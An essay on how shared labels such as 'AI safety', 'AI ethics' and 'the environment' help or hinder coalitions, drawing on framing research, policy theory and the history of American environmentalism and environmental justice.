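# How umbrella labels unite or split coalitions working on AI harms

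## What a shared label can do for a coalition

People who work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) mainly call their work AI ethics, AI safety, responsible AI or alignment, and in 2026 some American campaigners added "pro-human". These groups want many of the same things but occasionally treat each other as opponents. In 2023, for instance, safety and ethics researchers quarrelled in public over open letters that warned of the dangers of advanced AI. In other causes, many groups have accepted a shared name. "The environment", for example, came to cover wilderness, pesticides and city smog.

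An umbrella label is one name for groups with different concerns, used by the groups or by outsiders to present them as a single cause. Each group, such as machine-learning researchers, trade unions, parents or churches, is a constituency with its own reason to care. A coalition is a set of constituencies that act together on something while remaining separate organisations. A shared label does not guarantee cooperation, and groups can cooperate for years without one. Most research on how labels affect coalitions comes from outside AI, from sociologists who study protest movements and political scientists who study how governments choose which problems to address.

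### Four names for work on AI harms

AI ethics means research and advocacy centred on fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of systems already in use. University researchers in computer science, law and the social sciences use the term, and so do many civil-rights groups. They apply it to problems such as a hiring program that ranks women below equally qualified men.

Specialists usually use "AI safety" to mean work on preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control with advanced AI. Many of them worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Politicians and the general public often use the term to mean protection from any AI harm, including harm to children or consumers.

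Companies and governments commonly use the term "responsible AI" for their principles, teams and procedures for avoiding harm. A bank may have a responsible-AI office that reviews a lending model before the bank uses it.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend, but those who use the word disagree about whether it refers to the intentions of the system's designers, its users or humanity. The term is most common among technical researchers in AI companies and the research groups close to them.

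### How a word comes to carry an argument

Each of these names tends to come with an argument about what is wrong, who is responsible and what should be done. Social scientists call such an argument a frame. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines framing as selecting some aspects of a perceived reality and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text, in a way that promotes a particular definition of the problem, an explanation of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Many later writers use this definition. A frame need not include all four elements, and a single sentence can include several. Entman's example is the "cold war" frame in American news. Reporters who used it picked out foreign civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the cause, condemned them as atheist aggressors and recommended American support for the other side.

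Entman retells an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that wording changes choices. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 Americans. One programme would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain programme was chosen by 72% of people. When the researchers described the same choice in terms of deaths, so that the certain programme meant 400 people would die, 22% chose it.

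What a frame leaves out may matter as much to politics as what it includes. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders argued over whether to fight at once or to try sanctions first and probably fight later. Hardly any argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so journalists did not treat it as news, few people took it up, and leaders felt no pressure to consider it. Entman adds, drawing on the sociologist William Gamson, that some frames become part of an accepted term, such as "affirmative action", and anyone who then insists on a different term risks sounding unreliable or making no sense to the audience.

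By this standard, some of the four AI labels assume more than others. "Responsible AI" implies that the organisation that builds or uses the system should act, through its own procedures, and leaves out enforcement by outsiders. "Alignment" locates the problem in a gap between what a system pursues and what somebody intends. If a police force wants to track protesters and a system does so faithfully, the system has no alignment problem in this sense, although an AI ethicist would see plenty wrong with it. "Safety" implies that there is a danger to prevent but gives almost no indication of who faces it, which is presumably why the label can cover both chatbots for children and human extinction.

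Still, a frame in a text may not affect its readers. Entman notes that somebody with firm views on civil liberties might reject mandatory AIDS testing even when a pollster mentions only public health. In the disease experiment, each group also saw only one wording, and nobody had a stake in the problem. People in the AI debate hear rival wordings every week, and many chose a side long ago.

### What activists do with frames

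Sociologists used the idea of framing to explain how movements recruit. In their view, activists rework their beliefs, adjusting the story until other people want to join. David Snow and Robert Benford divided this work into three tasks in 1988, and *Framing Processes and Social Movements* (Benford and Snow 2000) restated them. Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and who or what is to blame. Prognostic framing proposes a solution, or at least a plan of attack. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act themselves. *Soc 924*, a University of Wisconsin–Madison course reading list on the subject, traces the three tasks further back, to a 1973 textbook by John Wilson.

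People who agree on one task may not agree on the next. Everyone in the American movement against the death penalty opposed executions, but the movement split into abolitionists, who wanted to end the penalty, and litigators, who tried to save individual clients. Even one person's diagnosis can be inconsistent. Dutch farmers in one survey blamed the European Union for their troubles but directed their anger at the Dutch government.

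How people diagnose a problem also seems to limit which remedies they find reasonable, according to some of the studies Benford and Snow reviewed. If that holds for AI, a person who traces harm to companies' incentives will want legislation and liability, while a person who traces it to an unsolved engineering problem will want more research. Both can call their cause AI safety even though they want different things from a government.

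Stressing how bad a threat is can make the motivational task harder. Benford found that American campaigners against nuclear weapons urged each other on by talking about how severe and urgent the threat was, how much their action could achieve, and how right it was to act. The more they stressed severity and urgency, the less they felt they could achieve, so they appealed to duty to keep each other motivated. Campaigners who warn that AI could end humanity have reason to expect the same difficulty.

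To attract people, a movement has to bring its frame and theirs closer together. Snow, Burke Rochford and colleagues (1986), in *Frame Alignment Processes, Micromobilization, and Movement Participation*, called this "frame alignment" (no relation to the alignment of AI systems) and distinguished four ways of doing it:

- Frame bridging links two existing frames that fit together but have had no organisational connection. West German activists against the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund did this in the late 1980s when they tied their cause to those of peace, ecology, women's, neighbourhood and labour groups.
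- Frame amplification sharpens a value or belief that people already hold, often in a slogan such as "Homeless, Not Helpless".
- Frame extension widens a movement's frame to take in concerns that matter to people it wants to recruit. The American Federation of Labor did so under pressure from employers, markets and government.
- Frame transformation replaces an old understanding with a new one, as when a Black feminist collective set out to overturn racist and sexist myths about rape.

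Snow and colleagues drew on field research in the peace movement, two religious movements and several neighbourhood movements. They held that some kind of alignment is necessary for anyone to take part. But this was the premise of their argument, and field research is better at showing how people came to join than at showing that nobody joins without alignment.

Bridging and extension matter most for umbrella labels. Groups that bridge can keep their own accounts of the world, but a group that extends its frame changes what it says it stands for, and existing members may object. Benford and Snow cite studies in which extension set off disputes over ideological purity, efficiency and turf. Ordinary supporters can also extend a frame. In the American labour movement between 1866 and 1886, they widened it in ways that the leaders found unacceptable.

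### Frames that several movements share

A few frames are general enough for several movements to use for their own causes. Sociologists call these master frames, and standard examples include "rights", "choice" and "injustice". The breadth of a master frame can determine which groups are able to use it. In Chile in the 1950s and 1960s, the left's master frame dealt only with working-class issues and had no place for feminism. In the 1980s, after the regime had repressed the left, opponents of the regime gathered around a "return to democracy", and this wider frame had room for a women's movement with its own demands. In Catalonia, the opposition to Franco united Catholics and Marxists, and people of different classes and ethnic groups, as their frames converged on a common one, according to a study described in the University of Wisconsin–Madison list.

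Both cases involved a dictatorship, a more obvious common enemy than most movements have, so it is hard to tell how much of the unity came from the broad frame and how much from opposition to the regime. AI campaigners have no single adversary like this. They disagree about whether the companies that build AI are opponents or partners, and some of them work for those companies.

### Frame disputes in the nuclear disarmament movement

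Groups with a common cause also fight about words. In a study published in 1993, Benford analysed disputes within the nuclear disarmament movement in Austin, Texas, where all the groups wanted to reduce the danger of nuclear war. He sorted the disputes into three kinds. Some were about diagnosis, or what the problem was and who had caused it. Others were about prognosis, or what to do. The rest, which he called frame resonance disputes, were about how to present reality so as to win the most support.

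Disagreement over blame caused much of the bitterness. Benford and Snow report that people variously saw the main source of the nuclear threat as a general decline in morality, runaway technology, the defence industry, capitalism, an outdated system of states, the United States, the Soviet Union, or both superpowers. Someone who blames capitalism will have trouble agreeing on a leaflet with someone who blames the Soviet Union.

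Disputes of this sort were pervasive in the movement. They shaped its structure, the relations between its organisations and its members' sense of who they were. Benford concluded that they damaged the movement but also helped it in some ways. Researchers later reported similar findings for the movement against the death penalty, the Ku Klux Klan of the 1920s, a Black feminist collective and the American labour movement.

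AI ethics and AI safety may still be able to be allies despite their public quarrel, because groups within a single movement quarrel too. But the Austin groups were all in one city and already agreed on which weapon they feared, whereas some AI groups fear biased or abusive systems that exist now and others fear systems that nobody has yet built. Benford (1997), criticizing the field from within, thought it was time for systematic empirical studies of how movements frame issues.

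### From a word to a policy

A movement can have a popular name without influencing government. Two ideas from political science help explain how a popular name can lead to influence.

In 2016, the public-policy scholars Béland and Cox described certain ideas as "coalition magnets". These ideas are ambiguous enough that groups with different interests can each find something in them to like, and powerful policy entrepreneurs (people who push a proposal and look for allies) use them to build coalitions. Béland and Cox's three examples are sustainability, social inclusion and solidarity. A manufacturer and a conservationist can both favour sustainability while disagreeing about how many trees to cut down.

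This differs from an older theory by Paul Sabatier, in which shared belief systems hold coalitions together. If Sabatier is right, AI groups would have to settle many of their differences before they could cooperate for long. Béland and Cox's view implies that the groups could cooperate without settling them, as long as someone with enough standing offered a suitable word. However, all three of their examples are ideas that people did use to build new coalitions. These examples show that ambiguity can help, but not how many ambiguous ideas attracted nobody. It is also hard to tell how much the word itself contributed, because their second ingredient is a skilled and powerful entrepreneur, who might have built the coalition under another name.

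Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who study how issues rise and fall on the American political agenda, look at what happens inside government. They use two terms, policy image and policy venue. *Nuclear Energy* (2006), a working paper on British nuclear power, defines the image as how people portray a policy and the venue as the set of institutions with jurisdiction over it. The two affect each other. As long as an issue is seen as a dull technical matter, a small circle of officials and interested firms can deal with it among themselves. Once somebody persuades a different institution that the issue is its business, or connects it with the large political questions of the day, outsiders get involved and the original circle loses control.

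In a 1991 passage quoted in Hudson's *Subsystem collapse*, Baumgartner and Jones wrote that a change of venue can lead to dramatic reversals of policy. They used "subsystem collapse" for changes that let interests unfriendly to an industry intrude in critical ways on decisions about it.

Quarrels over AI labels are partly about who gets consulted. An official who thinks of AI as an alignment problem will probably call in computer scientists, many of whom work for AI companies. The same official would probably consult civil-rights lawyers and courts if the problem were framed as discrimination, or unions and labour ministries if it were framed as a threat to jobs. Each group therefore has an interest in the label that gets its own experts consulted, whether or not that label is accurate.

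*Nuclear Energy* applied the model to fifty years of British nuclear policy and found some support for the link between image and venue, but also found that the model accounted poorly for outside events. This weakness matters for any history of AI labels because the release of a startling new AI system could change AI's image whatever people call it, just as a reactor accident changes the image of nuclear power.

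### Breadth and commitment

These theories suggest that a vague label lets more groups join a coalition, but it commits them to less and is easier for others to take over.

The case for breadth goes back to the German sociologists Jürgen Gerhards and Dieter Rucht, who studied the West German campaigns. They proposed that a frame covering more problems can reach more social groups and mobilise more people, as long as people find the connection between the problems plausible. A voter might reasonably wonder whether rising electricity bills, biased hiring software and human extinction have anything in common besides AI.

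Evidence on the other side comes from *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016), a study of more than 5,000 protesters at 29 demonstrations. Protesters shared the organisers' frame more often when it concerned people's everyday lives than when it was abstract, technical or distant, and more often when it blamed a specific person or organisation than when it blamed a general actor or an intangible cause. By this measure, a demand that one named company pay for one specific harm is a stronger message than "make AI safe". Everyone in the study was already protesting, so the result is better evidence of what unites supporters than of what attracts new ones. But *Protesters on message* (Ketelaars et al., 2017) argues that protesters with a unified message should have a better chance of success, because politicians can see that they are united.

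The other drawback of a shared label is that companies can capture it. If there is no agreed test for when the label applies, nobody can say who is misusing it, and a company can use the vocabulary of ethics or safety to gain credit without changing its conduct. Critics call this ethics washing or safetywashing. The policy entrepreneurs Béland and Cox describe can be companies as well as campaigners. A firm with a large communications budget is well placed to decide what "responsible" means in practice, especially if it also employs many of the people who work on the subject.

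A company that uses a label hypocritically may discredit the word for everyone. Benford and Snow argue that a frame is more credible when a group's actions match its words. They cite the Chinese democracy movement of 1989, in which students gained support partly because they did what they said and the government did not. Those studies concern an organisation's own inconsistency. It is a plausible guess that one company's hypocrisy also discredits a campaigner who uses the same word, but the studies don't test this.

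A narrow label has drawbacks too, as Chilean feminists found when the left spoke only for workers. The women's movement there kept specific demands under a very general heading, which suggests a way to soften the trade-off. A coalition can pair a broad name with a short list of precise demands. Its members still have to agree on the list, though, and the Austin groups would have started arguing again at that point.

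### Telling the effect of a label from other causes

A coalition that grows after it takes a new name may have grown for some other reason. In the American civil rights movement, the "rights" frame won out over rival frames. A historical study that Benford and Snow cite found that this depended on who controlled important funds, who had the favour of political elites and which organisations those elites repressed, not simply on the frame's appeal to more people.

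The best contrary evidence Benford and Snow found is a comparison of 15 organisations of homeless people in eight American cities. Daniel Cress and David Snow examined the groups' organisation, tactics, political conditions and framing, and identified six combinations that led to some form of success. A clear diagnosis or a clear remedy appeared more consistently than any other condition. A definite account of the problem and its solution helped these groups, but the study gives no reason to think that a catchy name would have helped as much.

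To attribute an effect to a label, one has to know who chose it, and whether the people it covers use it for themselves or got it from journalists, funders or opponents. One also has to know who joined, preferably from signatures, money or joint lobbying, because statements of support take little commitment. The groups that stayed out matter as much, and so do their reasons. Some dislike the word, and others would refuse to work with the people behind it under any name. What reached the agenda also matters, because a label can bring many people together around one member's priorities and leave the rest with nothing. At each step, something else might explain the result, such as an accident, a rich donor, a change of government or a good organiser. Experiments that change only the word and alliances that formed without a common name are the most useful evidence for separating the label's effect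 from these other causes.

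## How "the environment" joined separate causes

Americans campaigned against dams, dirty water and the killing of birds for most of a century before anyone treated these as one cause. The historian Adam Rome, writing for Process History, found that nobody used the phrase "environmental movement" until planning began for the first Earth Day, held in April 1970. By the end of 1973, the United States had an environmental agency and several strict national laws. The law professor James Boyle argues that the concept of "the environment" made it possible for these separate causes to form a coalition, and the historical record supports part of his argument.

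### Separate causes before the 1960s

In the early twentieth century, "conservation" mainly meant careful use of natural resources. Gifford Pinchot, who ran the US Forest Service, wanted trained experts to manage forests and rivers to serve the most people for the longest time. Preservationists wanted to keep wild places as they were. Their best-known leader was John Muir, the first president of the Sierra Club.

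The two positions conflicted over Hetch Hetchy, a valley inside Yosemite National Park. San Francisco wanted to dam it for water and power, and the plan gained support after the earthquake and fire of 1906. Muir wrote that people might as well turn their cathedrals into water tanks. Pinchot told Congress in 1913 that the valley would do the most good as a water supply. The Sierra Club split, with some San Francisco members siding with the city. Congress approved the dam that December, and the valley is still a reservoir.

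Today both sides could call their case environmental, since one wanted clean water for a city and the other wanted an intact valley. A common word would probably not have helped. Muir and Pinchot knew each other well and had toured the western forests together in 1896, but no plan could both flood the valley and preserve it.

Hunters and birdwatchers had their own organisations. Even around 1970, most active members of environmental groups were hunters and fishermen, according to *What happened to the environmental movement?* (2013), a review of one of Rome's books.

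In the cities, reformers worked on garbage, smoke, sewage and factory poisons. *The origins of American environmentalism* (2021) recounts that Toledo, Ohio, started a municipal garbage service under a radical mayor around 1900, and that Milwaukee did the same. In Milwaukee, the socialist John R. Commons set up health and safety measures for workers. The physician Alice Hamilton identified new industrial poisons. Women's groups lobbied for clean water and smokeless skies and called this work "municipal housekeeping".

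*Forcing the Spring* (Gottlieb, 2005) describes the protection of nature and the reform of city life as separate movements, with different supporters, for much of this period. A few people, such as the wilderness advocates Robert Marshall and Benton MacKaye, were interested in both. Gottlieb objects to histories that tell the whole story through Muir and Pinchot and leave out Hamilton. On his account, people had struggled over pollution for more than a century, so historians who date the concern from 1970 are wrong because only its name was new then.

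### Boyle's argument

*A Politics of Intellectual Property* (Boyle, 1997) uses environmentalism as a model for a movement to protect the public domain, the stock of works and ideas that nobody owns. Boyle thought the public domain's defenders were where environmentalists had been in the 1950s or 1960s. Like park supporters, hunters and birdwatchers before them, librarians, software developers and biographers each had a grievance but did not see that their grievances were related.

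His argument starts from a weakness in democratic decisions. When a power station causes acid rain, a few well-organised owners get most of the benefit, while the damage is spread across many people. Each of them loses too little to make a fight worthwhile, and many never learn what they lost. Someone who does object can speak only for "my lake", and one lake rarely outweighs the jobs and profits expected from a development.

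Boyle argues that two academic disciplines helped to change this. Ecology, the study of how living things depend on each other and their surroundings, showed that people's interests were connected. A duck hunter who saves a wetland also prevents erosion and keeps water clean for people who don't hunt. Welfare economics explained that the damage kept happening because markets often fail to charge people for the harm they do to others. Anyone who accepted both ideas had to conclude that markets would regularly damage fragile natural systems, perhaps beyond repair. This gave many people a common reason to want government to act.

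According to Boyle, the environmental movement invented "the environment" as a name for what separate groups had in common, so that "farmers, consumers, hunters and birdwatchers could all discover themselves as environmentalists". MIT Technology Review's *Intellectual-Property Ecology* (2002) reported that he asked a conference at Duke University in November 2001 what birdwatchers and bird hunters share. He restated the comparison in *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003).

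Boyle conceded that tracing the environmental movement to two disciplines might be an oversimplification, and he wrote that ideas alone could not have created it. Environmentalists built on feelings that hikers, campers and birdwatchers already had. Boyle quoted William Ruckelshaus, the first head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), who said that people in Denver wanted to see the mountains again and people in Los Angeles wanted to see one another. Ruckelshaus also credited colour television, because a yellow discharge into a blue river had looked unremarkable in black and white.

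Boyle also saw a danger in the economic half of the argument. The idea of uncharged costs energised environmental debate, then began to dominate it. Economic arguments sometimes persuade people unmoved by moral appeals, but they cannot express everything campaigners care about. He took the warning from the ecologist Aldo Leopold, who wrote in the 1940s that most wild species have no economic value, and that when one we love is in danger, "we invent subterfuges to give it economic importance". Leopold's example was songbirds, which ornithologists had defended with shaky evidence that insects would overrun the country without them.

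Hunters and birdwatchers are a poor example of Boyle's point, because they could see without a theory that both groups wanted plenty of live birds. In 1886 George Bird Grinnell, the editor of a hunting magazine, founded the first Audubon Society to protect birds. A year later he helped Theodore Roosevelt found a club for big-game hunters. From 1934, federal law required duck hunters to buy a stamp, and the government spent the proceeds on wetlands that birdwatchers could also enjoy.

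According to *The Prehistory of Earth Day*, the opening chapter of Rome's book on the event, few organisations before 1970 worked on both rural and urban problems. The old conservation groups dealt with wildlife and wilderness, while single-issue groups such as Stamp Out Smog in Los Angeles and Citizens for Clean Air in New York led the campaign for cleaner air. A wilderness hiker and a mother worried about soot had no obvious reason to attend the same meeting, so if the concept of "the environment" united any groups, it probably united rural conservationists and urban clean-air campaigners.

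### How the word changed its meaning

"Environment" is an old word with a fairly new meaning. *The Environment* (Warde, Robin and Sörlin, 2018) traces it to the essayist Thomas Carlyle, who borrowed it from French in 1827. It meant the circumstances around whatever a writer was interested in, such as a great man, a species or a nation. The philosopher Herbert Spencer popularized it in this sense in the second half of the nineteenth century. An environment acted on things, and nobody thought of it as something that could itself be harmed.

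Warde and his co-authors date the change to 1948, when the American ecologist William Vogt published *Road to Survival*. Vogt put population growth, soil erosion, overfishing, industrial waste and the loss of species into one story about the whole planet. He wrote that an eroding hillside in Mexico affected Americans' living standards. The book reached an estimated 30 million readers.

In *A Planet-Changing Idea*, a review of their book, Deborah Poskanzer (2019) argues that 1948 is too early. She thinks Vogt and his contemporaries still used the word "environment" in its older, limited sense. She finds "the environment" used as a name for one global thing only from about 1960, in studies of nuclear fallout and in articles by the biologist Rachel Carson.

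This disagreement affects how strong Boyle's argument is. If the modern concept existed by 1948 and reached millions of readers, it was available for two decades before a movement formed around it, so it was not enough by itself to create one. If Poskanzer is right, the concept and the public concern developed together in the 1960s, and it is much harder to tell which caused the other.

Scientists and officials were using the concept of "the environment" before anyone called themselves an environmentalist, and Warde and colleagues describe its rise as an accident. Their best example is the Natural Environment Research Council, which the British government set up in the mid-1960s to fund research on oceans, land and air. None of the scientific disciplines involved wanted "environment" in the title, but each had rejected the names the others proposed, and "environment" was everyone's second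 choice.

The American policy scholar Lynton Caldwell chose the word deliberately. In 1963 he asked whether "environment" could become a focus for public policy. He described a traffic jam on a Los Angeles freeway. One expert would see congestion, another air pollution, and others a problem of engineering, finance or city government, but no one was responsible for the whole problem. Caldwell hoped that a general concept would help officials see all of it. Boyle's argument is similar but concerns hunters and birdwatchers rather than government departments.

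### Concern grew under several names

In *Silent Spring* (1962), Carson showed how pesticides sprayed on crops and gardens passed from one living thing to the next, and she called them partners of radiation. Many Americans already feared fallout in their milk. In November 1961, about 50,000 women had gone on strike from housework to protest against the arms race, and their movement's slogans included "Pure Milk, Not Poison". Carson's comparison gave people with that fear a reason to think about pesticides too, which made it an example of frame bridging.

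Rachel Carson often used the word "environment", though usually with a modifier, as in "man's total environment". The titles she considered for *Silent Spring* included "The Control of Nature" and "Man against the Earth". The chemical industry's attacks on the book made her more famous, and President Kennedy asked his science advisers to report on pesticides. Garden clubs, university women and the League of Women Voters championed the book. Professional ecologists, many of whom had avoided politics, set up a public affairs committee the following year.

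Public interest in the environment rose fast in the 1950s and 1960s. *Give Earth a Chance* (Rome, 2003) reports that the Sierra Club had 7,000 members in 1950, and that membership doubled in the 1950s, doubled again between 1960 and 1965, and then tripled by 1970. It also reports that magazine coverage of environmental issues rose by more than 300% between the late 1950s and the late 1960s. Historians usually explain the movement by post-war prosperity, new hazards such as fallout and synthetic chemicals, and the spread of ecological ideas. Rome accepts all three but thinks they explain only why environmentalism came after the Second World War, not why it took off in the 1960s. To explain that, he points to liberal politicians, middle-class women and student radicals.

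These people often campaigned under other names. In the 1950s, the liberal intellectuals Arthur Schlesinger and John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a rich country should spend more on things that individuals cannot buy on their own, such as clean air and parks. Democrats took up their case as "the quality of life". Kennedy's interior secretary called his programme "the new conservation". President Johnson held a conference on "natural beauty" and signed almost 300 conservation and beautification measures, including laws on air and water pollution, wilderness and endangered species. These laws were weaker than those of the early 1970s, but they covered most of the same subjects.

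Broad coalitions also formed without the label "the environment". At the end of the 1960s the League of Women Voters brought almost forty labour, municipal and conservation groups into a Citizens Crusade for Clean Water. A union, a city government and a fishing club could agree on a concrete problem such as sewage in a river. The Sierra Club won its major victory of the 1950s, stopping a dam at Echo Park in Dinosaur National Monument, by campaigning about a single valley, much as it had in its losing fight over Hetch Hetchy.

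The word "environment" did not create concern about smog, pesticides, wilderness or population growth, and allies could find each other without it. But people in the 1960s lacked a sense that these issues were parts of a single crisis. *The Prehistory of Earth Day* credits Earth Day with spreading that idea and with giving environmental activism a name.

### Earth Day, 1970 and 1990

Gaylord Nelson, a Democratic senator from Wisconsin, had tried for years to interest Congress in the environment. In September 1969 he promised a nationwide "environmental teach-in". Opponents of the Vietnam War had held political debates and lectures on campuses, called teach-ins, to get students thinking and then acting. Nelson hired a small staff of young activists, most of them from the antiwar, civil rights and women's movements. They found "teach-in" too academic and asked an advertising writer, Julian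 Koenig, for alternatives. One of his suggestions, "Earth Day", first appeared in a full-page newspaper advertisement in January 1970.

About 1,500 colleges and 10,000 schools held events that spring. KCRW's *The History of Earth Day* counts more than 12,000 events and 35,000 speakers. Congress closed for the day because two-thirds of its members, from both parties, were speaking at events. Curwood (2026), in *The History of Earth Day*, gives the usual attendance figure of 20 million, about a tenth of the population. Many of them must have been pupils whose schools held events, so the figure is a better guide to Earth Day's reach than to people's commitment.

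The national staff did not tell local groups what to say. Organisers argued among themselves about what counted as an environmental issue, whom to invite and whether to ally with other movements. They also used different names. Birmingham, Alabama, had a Right to Live Week, Cleveland had a Crisis in the Environment Week, and school groups chose names such as SLOP (Student League Opposing Pollution). The idea was broad enough for each town to apply it to its own complaint. This fits Béland and Cox's account of ambiguous ideas that attract coalitions, with Nelson as the entrepreneur, although he gained allies largely by giving up control.

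The twentieth-anniversary Earth Day, in 1990, offers a rough test of how much the name contributed. Organisers used the same name and had far more professional help. In *The Genius of Earth Day*, Rome (2014) describes a budget of $3 million, focus groups, a slogan and an advertising consultant who had sold Miller Lite beer. More than a million people came to Central Park in New York, and many big cities had larger crowds than in 1970. The press covered the environment heavily for two years, and several national groups reached record membership.

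Earth Day 1990 had a smaller long-term effect than the first Earth Day in 1970, as even its lead organiser, Denis Hayes, later acknowledged. The historian Adam Rome's explanation is that the 1970 event made thousands of inexperienced people work out what they thought, and many of them kept going. The 1990 campaign asked people to make simple pledges, such as recycling, and the young people it inspired mostly joined existing organisations.

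The comparison is good evidence that neither the label, nor money, nor a large crowd was enough. It is weaker evidence for Rome's explanation, because by 1990 the idea was no longer new and the easiest laws had already passed. Rome interviewed dozens of local organisers from 1970 and was impressed by how many were still active, but those who had stayed in the movement were presumably easier to find. Congress did act in 1990, greatly strengthening the Clean Air Act that November, although President George H. W. Bush had proposed the changes the year before.

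### The laws of 1969 to 1973

KCRW's account credits Earth Day with the EPA and with three major laws on air, water and endangered species. These were the main measures of the period:

- The National Environmental Policy Act, which Congress passed in December 1969, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead.
- The EPA opened in December 1970 and took over work on air, water, waste and pesticides from several departments.
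- The Clean Air Act of 1970 set up national air-quality standards to protect public health.
- The Clean Water Act of 1972 banned industries and cities from discharging pollutants into rivers and lakes without a permit.
- The Endangered Species Act of 1973 forbids federal agencies to put listed species at risk of extinction.

Earth Day cannot have caused the National Environmental Policy Act, because the Senate passed its version in July 1969, two months before Nelson announced his teach-in. The other measures came afterwards, and Earth Day probably helped them, since two-thirds of Congress had just spoken to voters about pollution. But several other factors also favored them.

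Disasters also helped join the separate causes. In January 1969 an oil well off Santa Barbara, California, blew out and fouled the beaches, and in June the oily Cuyahoga River caught fire in Cleveland. But the Cuyahoga had burned many times before, and a fire in 1952 did far more damage without causing a national outcry. By 1969 Americans were ready to see a burning river as a symptom of a larger problem. The idea of an environmental crisis may have helped them see it that way, but so may colour television or the photographs of the whole Earth that Apollo 8 astronauts had taken six months earlier.

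Electoral politics also helped. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress, and Senator Edmund Muskie of Maine, known as "Mr. Pollution Control", looked likely to run against President Nixon in 1972. Neither man wanted the other to get the credit for a popular issue. The Senate passed the Clean Air Act unanimously, and Congress overrode Nixon's veto of the Clean Water Act. Support was so broad that strong laws on air and water would probably have passed whatever people called the cause. Both laws had weaker predecessors from the 1960s, and each dealt with a problem that voters could see and smell.

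The word "environment" probably made more difference to the law of 1969 and to the EPA. A rule that every federal agency must consider its effect on the environment makes sense only if "the environment" is one thing, and a single agency for air, water and pesticides depends on the same idea. Caldwell, who had argued for the concept in 1963, advised the Senate committee that drafted the 1969 act and, according to Warde and colleagues, helped to define the EPA's role. Britain and France created environment ministries at about the same time without an Earth Day of their own, which suggests that the idea could spread among officials without a mass movement, even if rising public concern made them readier to use it.

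Of Boyle's two disciplines, ecology is much easier to see in these laws than welfare economics. One stated purpose of the Endangered Species Act is to conserve the ecosystems on which species depend. The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its main air-quality standards on health, regardless of the cost of meeting them, and the Endangered Species Act originally gave officials no way to weigh a species against the cost of saving it. Costs became central later. In 1981 President Reagan ordered agencies to show, where the law allowed, that the benefits of major new rules outweighed their costs, and the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act let power companies trade permits to emit sulphur dioxide. The danger Boyle described was real, but the coalition had won its most important laws before it learned to argue in terms of costs.

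## How environmental justice and party politics divided environmentalism

The American environmental coalition of 1970 later split in two ways. During the 1980s, people in polluted Black, Hispanic and Native American communities decided that the large environmental groups did not represent them, and they built a separate movement for "environmental justice". In the 1990s, Republican voters began to turn against environmental spending, though they had recently been about as likely as Democrats to want more of it. Some people who have studied these splits say environmentalists ignored too many people's problems, while others say they took on too many causes.

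### From a local landfill to a national cause

In 1978, a company in North Carolina began dumping waste containing PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, along rural roads to avoid paying for proper disposal. The state decided to bury the contaminated soil in Warren County, which was rural, poor and mostly Black. *The Environmental Justice Movement*, a history by the large national environmental group NRDC, puts the amount of soil at 6,000 truckloads.

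According to *The construction of environmental justice* (McGurty, 1995), the landfill's first opponents were mostly white and made the usual "not in my backyard" argument against a local dump. When they decided to try direct action, they needed people who knew how to do it, and civil rights activists joined them. Both groups objected to losing control over a decision about local land, and the activists connected that complaint to a history of racial injustice. The alliance changed the argument from "not in my backyard" to "environmental racism" and later "environmental justice", a frame that called the whole system of hazardous-waste policy into question. Police made more than 500 arrests in 1982, but the landfill still opened.

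The name "environmental justice" is older than this protest, where many histories of the movement start. In *The Spirit of Black Lake*, the historian Josiah Rector describes a conference on "environmental and economic justice and jobs" that the United Auto Workers held at Black Lake, Michigan, in May 1976. Companies were threatening to close plants if governments enforced pollution laws, and Chrysler had said it would shut a Detroit foundry with about 3,000 workers. Many at the conference therefore wanted the government to aim for full employment, so that workers would not have to choose between a job and clean air.

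By the mid-1980s, plant closures and the Reagan administration had weakened the unions, civil rights groups and environmentalists who had met at Black Lake. The programme behind the name shrank because these backers had lost power. Activists who used the name after that mostly fought particular dumps or incinerators, and the demand for full employment faded.

### Counting who lived near the waste

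After the Warren County protests, federal auditors examined four landfills in the southeastern states and found that three of the four surrounding communities were mostly Black. The United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination whose Commission for Racial Justice had joined the protests, then commissioned a national study, *Toxic Wastes and Race in the United States* (1987), which compared communities by the number of commercial hazardous-waste facilities they contained. On average, minorities made up 12% of the population in communities with no facilities, 24% in those with one, and 38% in those with either two or more facilities or one of the country's five largest landfills. Race predicted the location of facilities better than any other factor the researchers tested, including income and house values.

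The commission also reported that three in five Black and Hispanic Americans lived in communities with closed or abandoned toxic sites. More than half of all Americans did too, so this is much weaker evidence of unequal treatment.

Even the stronger figures come from a single point in time, so they cannot show whether companies chose places where minorities already lived, or whether house prices fell after a facility opened and poorer families moved in. The law professor Vicki Been raised the second possibility in the 1990s, in work cited in *Environmental Justice, Political Agenda Setting, and the Myths of History* (Melosi, 2000).

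This dispute gives activists a reason to choose their label carefully. When they say "environmental racism", they make a claim about why the waste is there, which opponents can contest, whereas "environmental justice" requires only that the burden be unfair. Chowkwanyun's (2023) review of research on the movement, *Environmental Justice*, describes a continuing tension between the two terms. Leaders in Augusta, Georgia, presented pollution to some audiences as everyone's problem and to others as a particular danger to African Americans.

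### How the frame joined pollution to civil rights

In a 1993 article, the sociologist Stella Čapek showed how the environmental justice label worked in Carver Terrace, a neighbourhood of mostly Black homeowners in Texarkana, Texas. The federal government declared the neighbourhood a toxic clean-up site in 1984, and residents successfully campaigned for the government to buy their houses and help them move. Čapek linked their ability to organise to their use of an environmental justice frame, which treated contamination as a violation of rights. Under this frame, residents were entitled to accurate information, a fair hearing, a say in their community's future and compensation.

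Čapek found that the environmental justice frame developed as local groups noticed that their grievances fitted a pattern and national organisations passed the term on to other local groups. Her study covers one successful neighbourhood, so it doesn't show how many others adopted the same language and lost.

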